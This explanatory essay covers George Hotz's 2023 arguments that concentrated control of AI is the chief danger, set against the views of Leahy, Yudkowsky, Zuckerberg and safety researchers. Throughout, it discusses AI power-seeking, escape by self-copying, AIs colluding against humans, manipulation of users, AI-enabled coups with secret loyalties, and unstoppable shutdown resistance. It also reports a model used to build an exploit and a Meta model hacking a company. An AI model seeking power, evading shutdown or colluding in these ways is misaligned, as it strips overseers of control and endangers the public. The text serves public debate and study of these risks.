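# George Hotz's case that centralized AI is the danger: Lex Fridman Podcast #387

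## Who is George Hotz, and what was the June 2023 interview about?

George Hotz, known online as geohot, is an American programmer and hacker born in 1989. He became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, later founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and now runs a small computer company called tiny corp. In June 2023 he spoke for more than three hours on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews researchers and engineers. Most of the talk was about chips, cars and code, but Hotz also argued that artificial intelligence is very dangerous, that the main danger is a small group controlling it, and that the remedy is to give it to everyone.

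He came to this view from hacking. In August 2007, aged seventeen, he became the first person reported to remove the SIM lock that tied an iPhone to a single phone network. In January 2011 he posted the private key for Sony's PlayStation 3, a secret number that Sony relied on to prevent piracy. Sony sued, and they settled that April on the condition that he never hack its products again. Both episodes were about who controls a machine after someone buys it, and Hotz later raised a similar question about AI.

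After working at Google and at Vicarious, an AI startup, Hotz founded comma.ai in September 2015. The company sells a device that sits on a car's windshield and takes over part of the driving. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator asked whether a planned version met federal standards. Hotz cancelled the product, and a month later comma.ai released the driving software, openpilot, as open source, free for anyone to read, copy and run. He stopped running the company day to day in October 2022. Soon afterwards he joined Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, for a twelve-week internship to fix its search function. He resigned after less than five weeks, saying he did not think he could make a real difference there.

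Hotz told Fridman that his next company, tiny corp, was a month old. He had founded it in November 2022 but launched it publicly on 24 May 2023, with about $5 million from investors. Its product is compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. In *the tiny corp raised 5M* (geohot, 2023), he estimated that the human brain has about 20 petaflops of compute, which would cost about $1 million to buy or $100 an hour to rent. The company aimed to "commoditize the petaflop" so that large organisations would not end up with most of the world's supply. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, and Hotz treated his figure as a unit, like horsepower, with 20 petaflops equal to one "person" of compute.

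He also gave a political reason for the company. In Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, another podcast interview from the same month, he said that seeing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testify before Congress had convinced him he had to do it. Altman testified on 16 May, eight days before the launch and half a year after the founding, so the hearing may explain why Hotz devoted himself to tiny corp but can hardly explain why the company existed.

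### The episode and its moment

Hotz had been on Fridman's show twice, in episodes 31 and 132, before returning for episode 387. Fridman posted the video, Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* (2023), on YouTube on 29 June 2023. The audio version, Lex Fridman Podcast's *#387* (2023), followed on 30 June and runs three hours and fifteen minutes. According to the chapter list on the episode page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *#387*, the part on AI safety takes up about 25 minutes and an earlier part on Eliezer Yudkowsky about twelve. The other chapters cover subjects including graphics cards, self-driving, video games and God.

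Hotz also discusses AI outside those two chapters. While describing his company's hardware, he objects to cloud computing because someone else owns the off switch. He makes his bluntest statement about the future of humanity while discussing code editors. The chapter on AI safety covers his politics but leaves out much of his forecast.

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model, but kept its inner workings secret. It did not release the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run it, or even disclose how many there were. Meta had been somewhat more open. In February it gave researchers the weights of a family of models called LLaMA, and within weeks somebody leaked them to the public. Hotz and Fridman both called LLaMA open source, but the usual term today for a model whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and run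 is open weights.

Altman had asked Congress to regulate the most powerful models. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, had recently told Fridman on the same podcast that it would almost surely kill everyone. His warning concerns superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The standard illustration is the paperclip scenario, in which an AI with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, uses up the world to achieve it. The AI doesn't hate anybody, but it is very capable and its goal leaves no room for people. Researchers use the term alignment for the task of preventing this, which means getting an AI to pursue what someone wants. Hotz used the same vocabulary throughout the interview, but he kept asking whose wants the AI would serve.

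### The future Hotz expected

Fridman asked whether Hotz agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason," he answered, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. Hotz thought nuclear weapons had not killed everyone because it is so hard for a government to get anything it wants by using them. The winner of a war wants to rule the other side's land and people, not radioactive rubble. His argument implies that AI is a weapon that can get its users what they want, so somebody will use it. He blamed human nature for this, not the nature of AI.

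When Fridman asked how the end would come, Hotz said the most obvious route was wireheading, a term that comes from the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre. People would stare at an endless feed of generated video and forget to eat or, in a milder version, stop having children. He took the idea from David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, in which a film is so absorbing that its viewers will cut off a finger to see it again. Hotz thought a single film would not hold a human brain for long, but a model that kept generating new material might. As with the button, somebody would control the feed. He told Fridman that the machine has no interest in manipulating anyone, but plenty of people do.

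He offered a rough measure of when resistance would fail. In 2023 people still made the videos on TikTok and the algorithm only chose among them, so a viewer was up against, at most, the ingenuity of one humanity. Once machines generate the material with the intelligence of a hundred humanities, he said, "you're done". At Hotz's figure of 20 petaflops per person, eight billion people come to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations per second, or 160,000 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10^21). A hundred humanities would be a hundred times that, far beyond any computer of 2023. It is not clear that his argument needs so large a number, since a feed has to hold only one viewer at a time, and he puts a viewer at 20 petaflops.

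Hotz began to qualify the "yes" almost at once. He conceded that it would probably be hard to get all of humanity this way because people differ so much, although he thought they differed less every year. About three minutes after agreeing with Yudkowsky, he narrowed his claim, saying that AI would kill everything we now call society but that the human species would survive. The survivors would rebuild, perhaps like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology. The AIs would probably die out, because no machine can yet reproduce without an industrial civilisation to make its chips.

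He went further in the Latent Space interview, which he recorded on 12 June, after the session with Fridman but more than two weeks before Fridman published it. He told the hosts he had been quick to agree with Yudkowsky, "but I don't actually really believe it." He then gave AI "a decent chance" of killing 95% of us. So he had already retracted his agreement before Fridman's listeners heard it. If 95% of people died, some 400 million would be left, enough for the species to survive, but it would still be by far the worst event in history.

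It is also hard to see how the figure follows from the route he had described, because people who stop having children die of old age, over decades. He gave the Latent Space hosts another cause, companies and governments whose interests are not those of the people under them, but he did not say how that would lead to so many deaths. I would not put any weight on the 95%. Hotz has a taste for dramatic numbers. In USENIX's *George Hotz*, a speaker biography from around the start of 2016, he expects "about 19 years left on this planet", which would put the end at about 2035. The general shape of his forecast stays fairly constant across the two June 2023 interviews, with a serious chance of catastrophe caused by people using AI and a small chance of extinction.

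### Slow machines, and no niche left

One might expect someone with this outlook to think that powerful AI was close. Hotz did not. He told Fridman that even a GPT-12, eight generations on from the model of the day, would not amount to general intelligence, which he defined as whatever humans have. His reason was the way developers trained such models. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, and its error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come:

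loss = −log p(next word)

A model with a lower average loss can be used to compress the text into a smaller file, which is why Hotz described this kind of training as maximising compression. He thought it led models to imitate the average. When he asked ChatGPT to help him write rap lyrics, the results reminded him of the verses people leave in YouTube comments.

He said that getting further would probably require reinforcement learning "in fancy environments". In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and is rewarded according to the results, so it can in principle do better than any human example. For the same reason, he was more impressed by AlphaGo and MuZero, game-playing systems that had surpassed the best human players, than by language models, which in his view wrote middle-school essays. This seems to conflict with the USENIX biography, which also reports that he "believes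 that compression is intelligence", since a model that gets better at compressing human writing should then be getting more intelligent. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that text alone is the wrong thing to compress, but he did not discuss this with Fridman.

Hotz had no doubt that AI would eventually surpass people at everything, but he expected it to arrive slowly. In June 2023 he was not using AI for his own programming because he found the suggestions poor. He guessed that he would start to use it a little in two years and rely on it heavily in five. Late in the episode he called general intelligence "a long way away", and he told Latent Space that the replacement of programmers was still 20 years off. Asked what role would remain for the human programmer, he said "nothing", and added that it was over for humans in general. He said people had always defined some niche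 in which they beat machines, but that niche kept shrinking as they gave up first chess and now language and creativity.

Hotz did not regard humanity's replacement by AI as a tragedy in itself. If the AIs went on to build a vibrant civilisation across the universe, full of diversity and complexity, then "more power to them, we'll die". The outcome he called horrific was AIs turning the world into paperclips and then dying out too. He told Fridman that he would not discriminate between biological and silicon life. His calm about AI comes partly from his reasoning about what is likely, and partly from accepting that worthy successors might replace us, which most people would count as a disaster.

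Hotz liked effective accelerationism, a loose movement in favour of faster technical progress, and held that acceleration was the only thing that had ever lifted people out of poverty. But he told Latent Space that the accelerationists were not serious and mostly complained on Twitter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money or career, and its members include many people worried about AI. Hotz called it an evil ideology because he thought it would sacrifice a few people to save many.

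In early August 2023, Hotz debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture. On 15 August he debated Yudkowsky in a live broadcast moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, available as Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). The June interview is a better source for the premises behind Hotz's arguments, which tend to get lost in a debate because each speaker answers whatever the other has just said. The security writer Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two men never isolated what they disagreed about, and estimated that nine tenths of the discussion was unproductive. With Fridman, Hotz had three hours and a friendly host, so he could explain in his own order what he feared, what he did not fear and what he hoped to build. Fridman sometimes pushed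 back, for instance on whether AI would help people make bombs, but he seldom pursued an objection for long, so the debates are the place to find sustained opposition to Hotz's views.

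## Why did Hotz fear a few owners of AI more than AI in everyone's hands?

Near the end of the interview, Hotz described a picture he had shown on his Twitch stream of a man in a chicken farm. He had said the man dominates the chickens because the man is smarter. When some viewers said the man was also bigger, Hotz pointed to a man among cows, which are bigger than he is. He told Fridman that if one organisation had all the intelligence, everyone else would be the chickens, but if everybody had it, there would be "no chicken man".

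The picture supplies the start of an argument that Hotz made in pieces, mostly in the chapter on AI safety. The steps come out of order in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, but they fit together like this:

1. Greater intelligence lets whoever has it dominate everyone else.
2. The harm will come from people who use machines on other people.
3. Power goes to bad people, so any attempt to give AI only to good people will end with bad ones holding it.
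4. In the population at large, good people outnumber bad ones. Hotz said that anyone who believes in democracy must already believe this.
5. The safest course is therefore to give intelligence to everybody.

Hotz said he had found roughly 95% of hackers to be good and 5% bad, and the reverse in business. He admitted that this might be his own bias, since the hackers shared more of his values. If these figures were right, a single owner of AI picked at random from the hackers would be bad one time in 20, which is not a terrible risk, but one picked from the business world would be bad 19 times in 20. His case against a few owners therefore depends much more on the claim that bad people get power than on the claim that most people are good.

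He supported that claim with his impressions of two professions and what he called a "common sense maxim", which is thin evidence. But a weaker claim would support his case nearly as well. If nobody has a reliable way to choose good owners, or to remove a bad one who commands far more intelligence than everyone else, even a modest chance of choosing badly is serious.

### Nobody, a few or everybody

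Hotz considered three rules for who may have powerful AI: nobody, only trusted authorities, or everybody. He wanted everybody to have it. He said he would respect someone who thought nobody should have it, just as he would someone who thought nobody should have guns. He rejected only the view that it should be limited to trusted authorities, asking, "Who are the trusted authorities?"

Hotz said he was worried "about alignment between me and AI company", whereas safety researchers usually ask whether a company can align its machines. A model that did what its maker wanted would be aligned in the usual sense but could still work against the person using it. Hotz said this was true of any AI that a big company runs in the cloud and was why people had to buy his computer, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

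When Fridman asked what Yudkowsky would say to this, Hotz said everyone should be scared of AI, but that he was much less scared of everyone having it than of a small trusted group having it. That comparison leaves out the position closest to Yudkowsky's own. In *Time* that March, Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Hotz's complaint about trusted authorities does not apply directly to a ban that covers everyone, though whoever enforced it would need a good deal of power.

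Hotz did not like anarchy, but he said he would always take it over tyranny because with anarchy "you have a chance". He later narrowed this, calling himself an anarchist about information but saying he wanted a state in the physical world. He argued that anarchy in a virtual world can't hurt you because you can turn off the screen. That distinction is harder to keep for a bomb recipe or a computer attack on a hospital, which start as information but do their damage in the physical world.

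Hotz's views on rulers were also less consistent than his argument requires. Asked about the drawbacks of Elon Musk's control of Twitter, he said he would swap the "oligarchy" that runs America for a monarchy under Musk, partly because electricity would be cheaper. He also said that dictators usually take power because the people want them. If that is right, a good majority with its own AI might still give power to one man.

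About eleven minutes earlier, Hotz had described his car company, comma.ai, as an absolute dictatorship, and defended it by saying that anyone who dislikes it can quit. That is a reasonable defence of a strict boss. He did not use it to defend the monarchy, and it would not work there, because leaving a country is much harder than leaving a job, and escaping an organisation that held all the world's intelligence might be impossible.

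### Guns, nuclear weapons and a filter for the mind

People who favour gun ownership often say that the best defence against a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun. Hotz told Fridman that he "kind of" subscribed to this for guns and "really" subscribed to it for intelligence. Fridman replied that a small trusted group controls nuclear weapons. Hotz repeated his point that such weapons have little tactical use. He added that a nuclear weapon can't defend against another one, except through the mind game of deterrence, whereas he thought AI could defend against AI.

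Hotz gave the example of propaganda. If an intelligence agency used a thousand or a million Twitter bots to try to change his mind, a powerful AI on his own computer could recognise the campaign and remove it before he saw it, as an ad blocker removes ads. He said he would pay a great deal for such an "AI firewall". The example suits his case unusually well, because the defender only has to hide some text. It is also awkward for him that he had earlier said he expected people to use AI as a weapon because it is tactically useful.

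Hotz told Fridman that intelligence agencies beat lone hackers because they can work slowly and steadily for five years. A filter might catch such a campaign, since the filter could also run for years. It would help less against a machine that argued openly and well, because labelling a message as persuasion does not answer its argument. Hotz would need a personal AI to argue back.

### Bombs, and the arithmetic of bad users

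Fridman's main objection was that a language model makes violence easier. Someone who wants to blow up a building faces many obstacles, such as finding a method or someone to hire, and a model removes some of them. He thought this would help people who had money but lacked the know-how to do harm on a larger scale.

Hotz replied that anyone stupid enough to ask a search engine how to blow up a building in the neighbourhood is not smart enough to build the bomb. He argued that a person who can't rephrase the question more academically won't be able to get the materials, which are "somewhat controlled", and that anyone serious enough to go through with it will find the information without AI. If Fridman's broader worry was that ill-intentioned people would become more intelligent, Hotz said, the remedy would be "intelligence control", in which only good people may have intelligence. He found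 that idea horrifying.

The reply is fairly strong if the chatbot only repeats what is already in the library. But it assumes that someone who lacks one of the skills of asking, buying and building lacks them all. That assumption would no longer hold if a system could supply all the missing skills and carry out some of the steps itself. Protection would then depend mostly on controls on materials, which are enforced by the physical state that Hotz said he wanted to keep.

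A calculation with invented numbers shows why the good majority does not settle the matter. Suppose 1,000,000 people have a powerful AI and 5% of them, or 50,000, are malicious. Suppose each of these has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%

The formula doesn't include the 950,000 good users, who matter only if they can stop attacks. If they stop nine in ten attacks, the chance falls to about 5%. With 100 million users and the same rates, they would have to stop 99 in 100 to bring the chance back to 39%.

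Giving AI to a single owner is also risky. If that owner were more than 39% likely to use it for something equally terrible, giving it to the million would be the better choice even with no defence. It would be the better choice on Hotz's figures for business people, but nobody knows the real value of either number.

Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a technology, once everyone has it, helps attackers or defenders more. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. A bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but that was luck. Bostrom argued that if some future invention makes mass destruction cheap and easy, civilisation will probably not survive without much stronger global government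 and policing, perhaps including surveillance of everyone. Hotz would accept anarchy to avoid tyranny, and Bostrom's remedy looks a lot like the tyranny he fears.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a way between the two in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed defensive acceleration, or speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without putting anyone in charge of everything. Hotz's AI firewall would be one such technology. But Buterin wanted to choose which technologies come sooner, whereas Hotz told Fridman that he was not a central planner and that the best ideas should win.

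### What happened when AI found the holes in PHP

In October 2026, bugs in PHP, the software behind some 70% of websites, tested the balance between attack and defence. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers had found the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif found a way to exploit them using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

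According to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a fix that changed about 200 files. Word got out the day before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own attack. The patches came out on 21 October. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported the next day that many operators had taken their websites offline as a precaution and that AI had helped defenders test the repairs.

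Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after the patches, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. A week later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls across four countries. Still, Whittaker judged at the end of the month that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

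This is decent evidence that AI can help defenders as well as attackers, but weaker evidence for giving AI to everybody, because the defence relied on a head start. For ten weeks, only a few people knew about the flaw. They had also used a model that OpenAI was releasing to selected defenders around that time, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. If every attacker had been able to make the same discovery in August, good people would still have outnumbered bad ones, but they would have had no patch to install.

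The programmer who blogs as antirez draws the opposite lesson about restricted access. He argues that volunteers who maintain free software can't find all their own bugs if they are outside the companies' special programmes, while motivated enough attackers will get a strong model or train an open one for the purpose. Both views can be right, since a short head start for defenders helps only if the people who have to fix the bugs get it too.

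### Trusted users only

Anthropic's release of its strongest models is close to the arrangement Hotz rejected. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers that model only to organisations it has vetted, for work in cybersecurity and biology. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Anthropic launched the earlier Mythos 5 with access for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. At one point Mythos 5 became unavailable altogether, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the government approved.

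The trusted authorities Hotz asked about are, in this case, a company that draws up the list and a government that can interrupt it. Unlike the chickens, who are left with nothing, members of the public get most of the same intelligence, without certain dangerous skills. The restrictions can also loosen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after deciding that only a handful of organisations could safely have such a model. Hotz's three rules don't account for an arrangement in which access depends on the task and changes over time.

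Hotz could fairly reply that a secret model may not stay with the people who were meant to have it. antirez points out that the weights of a closed model take up only a few terabytes, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the leading companies assume Chinese spies have already got in and could take what they really wanted. If so, restricting a model to "only trusted authorities" would in practice leave it available to the most skilled thieves as well.

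### Safety researchers with the same fear

Many people who worry about AI safety fear central control as much as Hotz does, though he talked as if they wanted it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey a single leader. Someone might also build secret loyalties into the systems, or let only a small circle use the best tools for planning a takeover. The paper gives Hotz's argument a mechanism it lacked, one that works even if those in power start out no worse than anyone else.

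Kokotajlo calls it "terrifying" that between one and a hundred people might set the values of the AIs that reshape the world, but he differs from Hotz on the remedy. He thinks the advantages of size in AI are so great that, unless governments coordinate early, one to five companies will end up with nearly all of it, each running a few minds copied a million times. He considers it more realistic to accept a small number of AIs and let everyone vote on what values they must have.

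Hotz assumed that whoever owns the machines decides what they do. Kokotajlo wants everyone to decide, even if only a few people own the machines. But someone must count the votes and put the result into the machines, and if Hotz is right that bad people get power, they could end up doing this. The plan also depends on solving alignment, which Kokotajlo says nobody has done.

### Zuckerberg takes up the argument

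In 2023 Hotz surprised himself by calling Mark Zuckerberg "the good guy", because Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had released LLaMA. Three years later Zuckerberg argued much the same thing as Hotz in a manifesto. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the manifesto appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were raising (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

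Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* treats safety as a question of who holds power. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, every system would be more secure. He adds that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people want incompatible things.

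The example of the lawyers is a poor match for an attack with a new virus, because courts already have judges and rules and let each side answer the other, while an attacker does not wait for a reply. Zuckerberg seems to see this, because he does not rely on equal access alone. He wants society's defenders to be stronger and better equipped than attackers at all times, and he would give the government early versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems first. That is a sensible answer to the problem of bad users, but it brings back an authority with more intelligence than everyone else, and Hotz would want to know who was in charge of it. Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI able to improve itself might come to have more intelligence than the rest of the world combined, even if it ran on only a fraction of the world's computers.

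Platformer's column on Zuckerberg's manifesto agrees that concentrated AI power "really is terrifying", but objects that he never explains how his balance would cope with a harm that nobody can learn from and repair, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. It also notes that his proposals match Meta's business interests. The columnist discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor. The objection about irreparable harm does not depend on who makes it, and it also applies to Hotz.

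Zuckerberg's plan for biological weapons is to control the physical production of dangerous materials, speed up the development of cures, and change course if harmful cases begin to appear. The first measure resembles Hotz's reliance on controls over what goes into a bomb. Changing course works when the early cases are small, but if the first case is a pandemic, it comes too late for the people who die.

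## Why did he not fear AI acting on its own, and how did Leahy and Yudkowsky answer?

Hotz worried about people using AI against other people. Safety researchers also worry about an AI that does harm nobody asked for, which Hotz told Fridman was "sci-fi B movie garbage". When Fridman asked about a model that writes viruses, Hotz said it would do so only because a person had told it to, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Fridman then suggested a program that gets onto the internet and installs itself on other machines, and Hotz dismissed that as another B-movie plot.

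Hotz expected the AIs to die out along with industrial civilisation because machines have such difficulty reproducing. A bird can live in the wild and make more birds, but a robot's microchips come from a fab, a factory so elaborate that Hotz thought it would take most of society to build another. When Fridman proposed robots that carry a 3D printer, Hotz asked how the printer would etch the silicon or dope it with the impurities that make a chip work. He therefore expected superintelligence to arrive long before "robustness", the ability to survive without civilisation.

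This gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone immediately, but it is a weaker reason for people to relax, because an AI that understood the problem could keep them working in the chip factories until robots could take over. An escaped program can also copy itself onto the many computers that already exist, without building anything. Yudkowsky later disputed the premise too. When Hotz told him that self-replicating machines were a pipe dream, Yudkowsky answered "bacteria" and said a superintelligence would have no reason to stick to silicon.

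Hotz dismissed the paperclip scenario, telling Fridman that "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI." He said safety researchers would build what they feared by insisting on one model under their control.

Some of Hotz's other remarks in the interview are less reassuring. He blamed manipulation on the people behind the machine, but he also said that a superintelligent agent could manipulate a person completely. Such an agent could also manipulate its own user, which would make it hard to say which of them was in control. Hotz also said there would be no way to turn AIs off. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has the technical power to shut down google.com, but Hotz thought the board would remove him if he tried, and expected financial interests to protect AI in the same way. Near the start of the episode, he had called it "horrifying" for people to build something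 and then throw away the knob that controls it.

### Leahy and the queen

Hotz and Leahy debated for 90 minutes on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 3 August 2023. Leahy granted that misuse was a grave danger, and said an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than the paperclip scenario. But he doubted that anyone would have an obedient one. Unless researchers first solved some hard technical problems, he expected many superintelligences that would fight or trade with one another and ignore people. He compared our prospects with those of horses after people found other ways to travel. He thought a group of clever people could solve the problem in about ten years, but they had to finish before someone built superintelligence.

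Hotz replied that if you own the computer and run the software, the AI is aligned with you. Leahy asked whether Hotz, with enough money, could make Meta's largest LLaMA model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't, but that this was a different problem, because an AI can be on your side and still be fooled. That distinction is fair, but he then said that a weaker intelligence will never be able to stand up to a stronger one. If so, the personal AI that was supposed to guard his mind against an intelligence agency would fail as soon as the agency had a better one.

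They then argued about whether an AI would seek power. Hotz said people crave power because their ancestors fought to survive for billions of years. AI has no such history, so if it sought power, that would mostly be because somebody had given it that goal. Leahy answered that a chess program is given only the goal of winning, yet it will swap a pawn for a queen because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. He argued that staying in existence and getting energy and money similarly help with almost any goal, so a strong enough planner will tend to pursue them.

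Hotz conceded the point and said he shouldn't have challenged it. He agreed that power-seeking was inevitable in an optimiser (a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal) and that people would build the kind of algorithm that produces it, although he did not expect it to come from GPT. He still argued that such an AI would seek power but wouldn't get it. An AI a hundred times smarter than everyone else would take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, he said, but the attack would fail if Azure had an equally clever AI checking its security with mathematical proofs.

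This defence works only if the AIs stay roughly equal. Hotz thought they would, because someone might discover an algorithm ten times better than the rest but not a million times better. Leahy replied that gains can compound. Suppose the tenfold improvement is enough for a single computer to match John von Neumann's ability as a mathematician. The owner can buy a thousand of these computers and set them to work on the next improvement. If they find another factor of ten, the owner is 10,000 times ahead. Hotz did not really answer this before the conversation turned to what federal agents would do with the computers.

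Leahy wanted people to coordinate before it came to that. He described coordination as a technology that people have improved over time. Two male chimpanzees from rival bands will probably fight, he said, while two men who have never met can sit in a room together. Hotz thought the men kept the peace because they were terrified of the state. A chimp has some chance against another chimp, he said, but he had none against the FBI. Leahy asked why, in that case, Hotz didn't live in Somalia. Hotz compared himself to a tiger that knows it is giving something up by eating the zookeeper's meat but isn't strong enough to leave. He wanted what he called individual sovereignty, in which people could produce their own food, water, electricity and health care, and only a large gang could overpower any one of them.

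Leahy then imagined a weapon that anyone could make from kitchen tools and that would destroy everything, with no defence possible. Hotz said that if such a thing existed, we were dead whatever we did. Leahy thought large numbers of people could agree not to build it. Hotz accepted that a group small enough for everyone to know one another might manage this, but he thought any larger group would need an "unbelievable degree of tyranny", and he would rather die. This is partly a matter of taste, and other people might prefer such an agreement. Hotz did not reject every rule of this kind, and he told Leahy he would support a legal cap on any one organisation's share of the world's compute.

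By the end, Hotz said he would treat an AI as an equal, lobby for its rights and hope it had no reason to kill him. Leahy answered that an AI would not care how nice people were to it unless somebody had worked out how to make it care, which was the technical problem he had been raising throughout.

### How long have we got?

Hotz was more cautious when he met Yudkowsky on 15 August. He began by accepting that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have any goal. He denied only that an AI could go from modest beginnings to godlike power inside a server farm and then kill everyone with tiny diamond robots. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on such rapid progress. If machines end up far enough ahead of people, he argued, it makes little difference whether they take a week or twenty years to get there.

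Hotz kept returning to when superintelligence would arrive because he thought a slow arrival would give people a chance to solve alignment, and that no politician would act without knowing whether the danger was one year away or a thousand. He predicted no superintelligence within ten years. Yudkowsky said it was much easier to see where AI was heading than when it would get there, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect extra time to save them. One viewer agreed with Hotz in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that timelines matter, but complained that Hotz treated not knowing the date as a reason to think it was decades off.

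Hotz did offer an estimate the next day on his blog, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). He put all the machines in the world at 2 zettaflops and all the people at 160,000, and said that the machines had 16 doublings to go. He reckoned that the world was making about 0.5 zettaflops of new compute a year, so the total would double every four years:

160,000 ÷ 2 = 80,000 ≈ 2^16.3

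16.3 doublings × 4 years ≈ 65 years

The multiplication is right, but four years is too long by his own figures. Adding 0.5 a year to a total of 2 is 25% annual growth. If production grows in proportion to the total, as he assumed, that growth compounds and the total doubles in 3.1 years.

His larger mistake was about the growth rate. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months.

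| Doubling time | Years from August 2023 | Machines catch up in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Hotz's figure) | 65 | 2088 |
| 3.1 years (his production figure, compounded) | 51 | 2074 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.5 | 2033 |

Epoch AI counts only AI chips, whereas Hotz counted every machine. But if AI chips made up only half of his 2 zettaflops, that would add just one doubling, or seven months. His figure for the brain also matters little at this rate of growth. If a brain has 1 petaflop rather than 20, the date comes about two and a half years earlier. The weakest assumption is that the growth can last, since chips and electricity may run short.

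Hotz found his result comforting. He wrote that an economy doubling every day would be scary, but one doubling every two years "sounds awesome". Compute is only part of the economy, though, and machines that matched humanity's total compute would not necessarily be as capable as humanity. They could also become dangerous well before that point. In the debate, Yudkowsky objected that the human total is misleading because people are bad at pooling their thinking. He said no crowd of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however much they practised.

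### Would the machines make a deal?

Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with us. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and the most powerful AIs to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons would outweigh a sun. He thought a superintelligence would move against people early, because people could build a rival. Hotz asked why the conflict would be between humans and machines, since humans also fight one another. He said an AI looking for raw materials could take Jupiter, where it would meet no resistance. Patel asked what would happen once the AIs had used up the easier targets, and Hotz said that was a problem for future generations.

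Much of Hotz's remedy depends on whether AIs can make reliable deals with each other. If they can't, ten of them might join forces against humanity, but afterwards nine could turn on the tenth, then eight on the ninth. An AI that expected this would have good reason not to join, so rivalry would give people some protection. If AIs can make reliable deals, a million of them with a million different owners could act as one, and distributing them widely would not divide the power.

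The two men argued it out using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, once, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way will both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would be clever enough to avoid this outcome and would have strong reason to try. Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" this was impossible for two complex systems with limited time in the real world.

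He knew of a contrary result. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

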